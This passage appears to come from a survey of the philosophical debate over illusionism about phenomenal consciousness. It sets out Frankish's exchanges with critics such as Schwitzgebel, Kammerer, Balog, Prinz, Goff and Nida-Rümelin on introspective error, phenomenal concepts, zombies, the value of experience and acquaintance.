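Amber Ross thinks illusionism fits common sense better than realism does on whether we can be wrong about our own experience. As Frankish reports her argument, real properties don't depend on what anyone believes about them. If a person's beliefs help determine what their experience is like, its phenomenal properties are more like the contents of a story. A realist must therefore allow that someone could have a false belief about the phenomenal character of an experience they are attending to. Ross argues that a plausible case is very hard to describe, and that any such case would conflict with the common intuition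 that we can't make this kind of mistake.

Frankish adds an example that Dennett used in 2005. In change blindness experiments, people look at an image that repeatedly changes colour, with a brief masking stimulus between presentations. They can fail to notice the change many times, although their visual systems must register it at some level. Dennett asks realists what they would say about their own phenomenal properties in this situation.

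People who eventually notice a change in an image can be asked whether the phenomenal properties of their experience had already changed before they noticed. If they say yes, their phenomenal properties might be changing all the time without their knowledge. If they say the properties changed only when they noticed, the properties seem to be products of judgment, as illusionists claim. They could also say they don't know, but Frankish doubts that anything could settle the question.

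Some realists can accept the first answer. Schwitzgebel thinks people are often overconfident about their own experience, and he leaves it open whether they are conscious of things they aren't attending to. A realist who identifies phenomenal properties with brain properties can also admit to not knowing and look to neuroscience for help, though someone would first have to work out which brain properties those are. Ross's argument is harder to avoid because it concerns experiences that people are attending to. Kammerer's blindfolded student, who briefly mistakes the touch of an icicle for pain, may be the case Ross thinks realists can't provide, unless he was attending to the razor he expected rather than to what he felt.

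Blackmore's "delusionism" raises a similar difficulty. She argues that because we find an experience whenever we introspect, we wrongly infer a continuous stream of experiences and a lasting self that observes it. She also thinks we can't find out, through neuroscience or introspection, whether we are conscious when we aren't introspecting. Frankish agrees that there is no continuous stream of phenomenal consciousness, but doubts that she can limit her denial to this. If some brain states are phenomenally conscious, and physical properties make them so, scientists could in principle check for those properties when we aren't introspecting. If Blackmore denies that this is possible even in principle, he thinks she should also deny that the properties exist.

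### Schwitzgebel's examples

Schwitzgebel tries to give the clear definition that Mandik finds missing, and to meet Frankish's challenge to find a substantive concept of the phenomenal that physicalists can accept. He thinks the usual kinds of definition fail because the concept doesn't break down into simpler parts, researchers disagree about what consciousness does, and synonyms such as "what-it's-like-ness" raise the same questions. He therefore defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as someone might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps and excluding doors, sinks and toys.

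His positive examples include the bright shapes people see when they press their palms against closed eyes, the tune of "Happy Birthday" imagined in the head, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, the thought "what a jerk!", and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the intestines, and an image that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it. He also excludes some mental states that a person isn't thinking about at the time, such as a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45 or a disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature, to ordinary psychological common sense, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

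Schwitzgebel also wants the concept to meet his "wonderfulness condition". It should leave room to wonder how consciousness is related to the brain, or whether snails have it. This wonder can be temporary, as when someone wonders where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until they rewrite it as y = (x − 1)² + 1 and see that y is never less than 1. Consciousness could likewise turn out to be a physical process, as long as the definition alone doesn't make this obvious.

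He then disavows the commitments that Frankish finds dubious. Phenomenally conscious experiences need not be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or immediately apprehended. They need not have non-physical properties, lie beyond the reach of science or resist physical explanation. He still assumes that only one obvious concept fits the examples and that this concept isn't "empty or broken".

Nida-Rümelin fixes the reference of her terms in a similar way. She thinks it is confused to say that experiences have phenomenal properties, and speaks instead of people having experiential properties, such as being in pain. According to Frankish, she first points to clear examples, such as suffering pain, feeling sad and being visually presented with blueness, and then uses metaphors and provisional descriptions to draw attention to what they have in common, without any theory of its nature. She argues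 that illusionists must either deny that the examples share such a feature or say that nobody ever has an experiential property, and she finds both options unattractive.

Frankish gives both of them much the same answer. He accepts that their examples share a real feature, and he praises Schwitzgebel for defining a neutral starting point that realists and illusionists can both use. But he thinks the feature could be that these states have properties we can introspect, which dispose us to judge that the states are phenomenal. Frankish says that because an illusionist can accept Schwitzgebel's definition, it isn't substantive in the way his own challenge required.

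Schwitzgebel had tried to block this move. He warns readers not to be "too clever and creative", and lists "quasi-phenomenality" and the disposition to judge that one is having wonderful experiences among the features he doesn't mean. He also argues that quasi-phenomenality fails the wonderfulness condition, because if being conscious meant being disposed to make such judgments, nobody could wonder whether a snail that makes none is conscious.

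This shows that the word doesn't mean quasi-phenomenality, but the feature it refers to could still turn out to be quasi-phenomenality. Schwitzgebel himself says science may find that all his examples share some functional property or brain process. His point about snails is also a stronger objection to identifying the feature with the disposition to judge than to identifying it with the physical property that triggers our judgments. A snail might have that property without being able to introspect it, so people could still wonder about snails.

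Frankish's reply has a weakness too. He counts a concept as substantive only if illusionists can't accept it. Schwitzgebel was aiming instead for a concept that is interesting and leaves the nature of consciousness open, and by that standard he does well. If the obvious feature turned out to be quasi-phenomenal, Schwitzgebel could say that phenomenal consciousness exists and that Frankish has helped to explain it. They would then disagree mainly about whether to call the feature "phenomenal".

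### Kammerer's answer to innocent definitions

Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, thinks there is more to the dispute than that. He describes a dilemma for illusionists, which he compares to Ulysses steering between Charybdis and Scylla. If they define phenomenal consciousness in a loaded way (Charybdis), it is easy to deny, but they may attribute to realists a view they don't hold. If they define it innocently (Scylla), denying it seems unattractive. Kammerer recommends the innocent definition. He argues that innocent definitions give people a concept that is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". Since realists have this same concept in mind, illusionists can deny that it applies to anything without misrepresenting them.

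Suppose villagers teach a visitor the word "haunted" by example, applying it to the old mill and the empty farmhouse but not to the church or the bakery. Nobody mentions ghosts, but the visitor may still form a concept that only a building with a ghost would satisfy. If there are no ghosts, no building fits that concept, even if the mill and the farmhouse share a real feature, such as creaking timbers. Frankish's reply to Schwitzgebel amounts to saying that the examples may pick out the creaking, whereas Kammerer would say that nothing is haunted.

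He also warns illusionists against redefining their terms so they can call themselves weak realists. In a passage quoted by Closer to Truth, he writes that for strong illusionists phenomenal states "are not to be found anywhere in reality", and he accepts that they can also be called "eliminativists", a name Frankish had avoided.

If Kammerer is right, Schwitzgebel's disavowals don't help, because people can't remove an assumption from a concept by saying they don't hold it. The concept would be empty, contrary to one of the two assumptions that Schwitzgebel kept. Whether the concept contains such an assumption is largely a question about how people think. Kammerer has one reason to expect that it does, since he holds that an innate theory of mind shapes introspection. Mandik observes that most people find their experiences quite ordinary, which is some evidence that it doesn't, though an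 implicit assumption might become apparent only when people try to imagine that they are wrong about having experiences at all.

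## Can felt qualities be real after all?

Katalin Balog and Frankish are both physicalists, but Balog is surer that phenomenal properties exist than that physicalism is true, while Frankish is surer of physicalism. Balog also argues that we can accept both. If she is right, conservative realism is a stable position and the explanatory gap is no reason to become an illusionist.

### A concept that contains an experience

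Balog's defence is a version of the phenomenal concept strategy, which Brian Loar introduced in 1990. The strategy accepts that there is an explanatory gap, but attributes it to how people think about their experiences rather than to anything non-physical in them.

Balog proposes that a thought about a feeling can contain the feeling itself, although thoughts don't usually contain the things they are about. When someone attends to a giddy feeling and thinks about how it feels, the giddiness is part of the thought. They couldn't have that thought without the feeling, and the thought refers to giddiness at least partly because it contains an instance of it. She applies this only to "direct" phenomenal concepts. A patient who tells the dentist "I am not in pain" is using an indirect concept, which doesn't require any pain.

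Balog thinks that a direct phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, and that this containment helps to determine what the concept means. Containment alone isn't enough for reference. The brain states behind the concept of an atom contain atoms, for example, but this has nothing to do with what that concept means.

Balog explains the gap by contrasting it with the case of water. Water's H2O composition, together with the laws of physics and chemistry, explains why it is transparent and drinkable, because our concept of water includes information about how water behaves. A direct phenomenal concept of giddiness includes no such information, since it uses the feeling itself to represent giddiness. So no amount of knowledge about how the brain functions will explain why a brain state feels giddy. The gap would exist even if the giddiness and the concept were both brain states.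 Balog allows that having a feeling gives real insight into it, but this insight doesn't reveal whether the feeling is physical.

Frankish replies that this explains, at best, why experiences might seem non-physical, not how they could be physical. If we had a concept of this kind for a belief, there might be a gap between what we learned about the belief through the concept and what we learned from neuroscience, but we might still readily accept that the belief was physical. We do have trouble accepting that pain is physical, so he concludes that the special concept isn't the source of the trouble. He also points out that, for Balog, an experience has its "very spectacular" phenomenal character even when nobody is thinking about it. If so, the puzzle arises before we apply phenomenal concepts.

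Tartaglia supports Frankish with an argument about phenomenal concepts. Many physicalists say that the concept of phenomenal red picks out an experience without describing it, and so can't conflict with physics. Tartaglia thinks this is plainly false. When he looks at a flower and thinks about phenomenal red, he thinks of an inner array of colour unlike anything on the petals or in his brain. If the concept didn't describe the experience, he argues, nobody would have found consciousness puzzling.

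This argument has less force against Balog than against most, because she agrees that phenomenal concepts give people a substantial grasp of their experiences. She and Tartaglia disagree about whether that grasp includes the idea that an experience couldn't be physical.

Balog's *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) defends the strategy against a dilemma that Chalmers posed in 2007. The dilemma concerns whatever feature of phenomenal concepts explains the gap. If we can conceive of a person's physical duplicate lacking this feature, physics doesn't explain the feature. If we can't, the feature doesn't explain our puzzlement, because zombies would have it too.

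Balog answers that we can describe the feature either in terms of feeling or in physical terms, and she thinks both descriptions can be of the same fact. The first explains why we are puzzled but can't be derived from physics, while the second follows from physics but doesn't explain the puzzlement. Her answer works only if we reject the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. Anti-physicalists use that principle to argue that physicalism is false because zombies are conceivable. She calls the result a stalemate, since each side is consistent given its own starting point, and thinks a physicalist may therefore go on believing in phenomenal properties. She finds it odd that illusionists would rather deny phenomenal consciousness than doubt that whatever is conceivable is possible.

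However, an example in the same article helps Frankish. Balog imagines yogis with direct concepts of certain brain states that have no feel. These concepts contain the states they refer to, just as our concepts of feelings contain those feelings, but the yogis don't find the states mysterious. She argues from this that no account of our concepts can explain our puzzlement if it leaves out feeling. But the example also suggests, as Frankish claimed, that containment alone doesn't make a state seem non-physical. And since Balog is a physicalist, she must accept that there is some physical difference between the yogis and us. An illusionist can attribute this difference to our introspection misrepresenting the states it detects.

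### "Miracle" or "mental junk"

Balog also argues against illusionism itself by asking how people could have concepts of properties that nothing has. People can form the concept of a unicorn by combining concepts of real things, but she thinks phenomenal concepts are too simple and direct for that. She therefore presents illusionists with a dilemma. If phenomenal concepts refer to properties that nothing has, it is a miracle that people can refer so directly to so many of them. If they refer to nothing, they are meaningless "mental junk". She suspects that illusionism sounds plausible only because we are already acquainted with the properties it denies.

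Frankish doubts that phenomenal concepts are simple. People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but don't find them distressing, and he asks whether their concept of pain lacks the emotional part of ours. He thinks links to other concepts and to sensory representations could help give phenomenal concepts their content, alongside our ability to recognise our own neural states.

He also suspects that these concepts involve inconsistent assumptions. If so, they probably don't pick out any property, even one that nothing has. But he denies that this would make them useless, since a concept can help us keep track of something that it badly misrepresents. His example is a group of real structures, called "Gregundra", that create the illusion of a Penrose triangle, an impossible object. They may have little else in common, so the best way to identify a Gregundrum is to see whether it looks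 like a Penrose triangle. We might similarly use phenomenal concepts to keep track of untidy collections of physical properties.

This shows that a very inaccurate concept can be useful, but it doesn't fully answer Balog. A Penrose triangle has bars and corners, which people have seen elsewhere, whereas she says phenomenal concepts have no such familiar parts. Frankish admits that explaining their content is "a major challenge for illusionism". He accepts her description of his sketch as hand-waving, but says it is at least "in the direction of a coherent research programme". But realists must explain how acquaintance works before they can use it to account for that content.

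Balog also accuses Frankish of bringing phenomenal properties in "through the back door". Frankish had suggested that if we knew everything about our introspective mechanisms, we couldn't clearly imagine a creature that had them but lacked an inner life like ours. Balog replies that zombies would then be inconceivable, and that conservative realism would be viable again. Frankish answers that he was describing how our concepts might change. He says we might come to think of our inner lives as processes that create an illusion, but that this wouldn't make phenomenal properties real, just as understanding a magic trick doesn't make the magic real.

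### Scientism and the value of experience

Balog suspects that illusionism stems from scientism, the belief that science is the best way to study everything. She imagines a super-intelligent creature of pure thought that has never felt anything. It could know all the biology and neuroscience of human beings, but she thinks it would know nothing about value or human significance.

Frankish denies that his view is scientistic. He relies on science to explain consciousness, as he does for the rest of nature, because he wants an account that human interests and biases distort as little as possible. He accepts that the arts, the humanities and spiritual traditions may capture insights that science can't easily express.

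In 2023 Balog developed the example into "Zombie-Mary", a physical duplicate of Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Zombie-Mary sees a roadside accident and feels no horror or sadness. Balog argues that Zombie-Mary can't understand why pain is bad, and so has no moral concepts. If illusionists are right, we are all like her. But a physical duplicate of an ordinary person would recoil from the accident, want to help and perhaps lie awake that night. Illusionists think horror consists of reactions like these, so they will reject Balog's description of Zombie-Mary as having no "gut reaction".

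Balog also thinks that believing illusionism could make people care less about themselves and others. She cites a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, which found that the more people think a creature is capable of experience, the more they want to avoid harming it. This is only indirect evidence, because illusionists still believe that people and animals feel pain. Balog accepts that if illusionism were true, we would have to believe it anyway.

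Frankish replied to her in his 2024 article on ethics. He defends the continued use of phenomenal concepts because they track how much things matter to us. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Frankish thinks pain is bad because of how it affects us. It captures our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for relief.

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has raised a more difficult problem about value. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in agony, unable to move, but remembers nothing in the morning. Piotr's zombie twin has the same brain states but no phenomenal properties. Many people will feel that Piotr's suffering is worse. If they are right, and nobody has phenomenal properties, real pain may be less bad than we thought.

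Frankish answers that we imagine the two cases differently. We imagine Piotr's pain by remembering our own, but we imagine the twin's state as a short list of desires and judgments. If illusionism is true and we could imagine the twin's state in full detail, we would be imagining the same thing as Piotr's pain. Frankish also asks what would be left of Piotr's pain without its functional aspects. Piotr would not be tense or afraid, would not want relief, and would not even believe he was in pain. Frankish doesn't find this worse than having all those reactions without the phenomenal properties. His first answer is the stronger one, since it is hard to make sense of a pain that the sufferer doesn't mind or notice.

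He thinks illusionism could improve our treatment of animals. Realists have to draw a sharp line between creatures that are phenomenally conscious and those that aren't, and no experiment could show where it falls. Illusionists can study how a creature perceives and reacts, and ask how we should care about it rather than whether we should.

### Prinz's reductive realism

In *Against Illusionism* (2016), Jesse Prinz defends conservative realism, which he prefers to call reductive realism. According to Frankish, Prinz thinks that illusionists and dualists both expect too much of a physicalist theory. Scientists infer, rather than deduce, that two things are identical when they occur together and one explains enough about the other. A theory of consciousness that met this standard would deserve acceptance, even if it left some things unexplained.

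Frankish agrees that scientists may first infer an identity in this way, but he says we then expect to be able to make sense of it by explaining the higher-level property in terms of more basic ones. He sees no reason to exempt consciousness, especially when the missing explanation concerns its central feature. If Balog's theory worked, it would provide a reason, because it predicts that this identity will remain puzzling even if it is true.

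Prinz gives a different reason. He says we know our experiences by having them, and that science can't supply this kind of knowledge. In his view, conscious neural states represent the world, and we know these states through their availability to higher cognition, without any further representation of them. We also learn something from them about how we see things. For example, we see boundaries between categories of colour that our minds impose on the world.

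Frankish calls this "an ingenious move" but isn't convinced. We can learn about an apple through access to a representation of it, but he doesn't see how that access could teach us about the representation's intrinsic nature. Colour boundaries arguably show only that experience misrepresents the world. He also argues that neural states affect our thinking through causal properties that correspond to what they represent. If phenomenal properties aren't themselves represented, they can't affect what we think, even if they have other effects.

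Prinz also argues that illusionism collapses into realism. He says we learn phenomenal terms by pointing to examples, and if those examples have physical correlates, the terms refer to the correlates and phenomenal properties are real. Frankish replies that a term we learn by pointing can also acquire a descriptive meaning, which its examples may not satisfy. He concedes that the examples do satisfy it if Prinz is right about phenomenal properties. The argument therefore works only if reductive realism is already true, so it can't settle the dispute.

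Prinz's second argument for the collapse starts from the premise that an illusion requires something to seem a certain way. If the seeming is a phenomenal state, illusionists haven't eliminated phenomenal properties. If it is a belief, they can't explain the richness of experience, which is more finely detailed than belief. Frankish answers that sensory representations can be finely detailed without being phenomenal, and that introspection might use them to represent a phenomenal property as "the phenomenal property with *this* kind of content".

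Prinz claims that the illusion may be as hard to explain as phenomenal consciousness itself. Frankish replies that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to fake it than to do it. That is true of stage magic, where the trick and the real feat are clearly different, but Prinz worries that a convincing illusion of pain might have to include everything that makes pain hard to explain. Frankish thinks we should distrust this intuition.

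### Views beyond physicalism

The two radical realists, Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin, hold different non-physicalist views. In *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness about that year's cruise, Goff calls himself a panpsychist, meaning he thinks consciousness is present throughout matter. He calls Nida-Rümelin a substance dualist.

In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, Goff (2016) distinguishes contradicting science from adding to it. Creationists who say the world is less than 10,000 years old contradict science, while people who believe in a God who never intervenes only add to it. Goff thinks realism about consciousness can also add to science without contradicting it, and that introspection gives us a reason to accept it.

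Goff favours Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does and that phenomenal properties are, or help make up, its inner nature. Suppose hunger always goes with activity in a certain part of the hypothalamus. Neuroscientists can describe what this activity does, and Goff proposes that the feeling of hunger is its inner nature. The feeling can then have physical effects without competing with a physical cause. Frankish had objected that this makes all causation phenomenal, but Goff points out that not every Russellian monist is a panpsychist.

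Frankish concedes that this form of realism need not contradict science, but he objects that it explains nothing. It makes no new predictions about how physical systems behave, and its evidence consists of private episodes that researchers can't compare. Goff says this makes consciousness harder to study but doesn't make introspection worthless. His reply is a reasonable defence of believing in phenomenal properties, but it doesn't give scientists a way to choose between theories of them.

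Tartaglia rejects physicalism for a different reason, although he agrees with Frankish that phenomenal properties are illusory. He argues that people worked out the physical picture of the world from their experiences, so physicalists who call experience illusory undermine their own evidence. He compares this to discovering that a book Egyptologists had relied on for a thousand years was completely unreliable.

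Tartaglia's alternative starts from dreams. If someone dreams about their own brain, the dream's real basis is in the sleeper's actual head, not the dreamed one. He suggests that waking experience likewise belongs to a reality beyond the world of space and time that science describes. In his view, we can say nothing substantive about this reality except that it exists.

Frankish accepts that an illusionist needn't be a physicalist, but he doesn't see what a reality we can say so little about could explain. He also denies that illusionism makes experience unreliable. Someone can be right that they are seeing a red postbox but wrong that the experience has a reddish feel. Our senses evolved to track things like postboxes, and scientific methods help us correct their mistakes. This largely answers the worry about evidence, unless Tartaglia is right that people can use their experiences as evidence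 only through the phenomenal aspects that Frankish calls illusory.

### Acquaintance

Balog, Prinz, Goff and Nida-Rümelin disagree about physicalism, but all four appeal to acquaintance. Goff claims the least for acquaintance, since he thinks introspection can give us good reason to believe in phenomenal properties without making us certain of them, just as sight gives us good reason to believe in a table. Frankish welcomes this, because evidence that falls short of certainty is open to challenge from theory.

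Nida-Rümelin makes a stronger claim, arguing that being in pain is the same thing as being aware of being in pain. Someone could misrepresent themselves as being in pain only if their awareness were separate from the pain, so on her view the illusion is impossible. She grants that theoretical considerations would favour illusionism if it could be true, but she thinks it is necessarily false.

Frankish can't see how the physical properties that science describes could reveal themselves in this way to a physical mind. He concludes that our sense of being directly acquainted with our experiences is itself part of the illusion. He remarks that "we are close to bedrock here" and doesn't expect to persuade Nida-Rümelin, who isn't a physicalist.

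Balog, a physicalist, defends a similar claim. In her 2023 article she argues that illusionists must each say something absurd, "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience. She supports this with her theory of concepts, on which awareness of a pain contains the pain and so can't occur without it. But an illusionist can agree that the awareness contains a real state and deny that the state has the phenomenal properties it seems to have, because even if awareness contains a state, we can be wrong about what the state is like.

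Philosophers have continued this argument since the symposium. Beghetto's *The Realist Dilemma* (2023) examines Anna Giustina's proposal that a "primitive" kind of introspection gives us infallible knowledge of our experiences. Beghetto argues that Giustina's notion of infallibility either leaves illusionism possible or undermines the claim that primitive introspection provides such knowledge. Shabasson's *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024) separates an experience from the subject's awareness of it, which Nida-Rümelin equates, and argues that phenomenal realism is incoherent.
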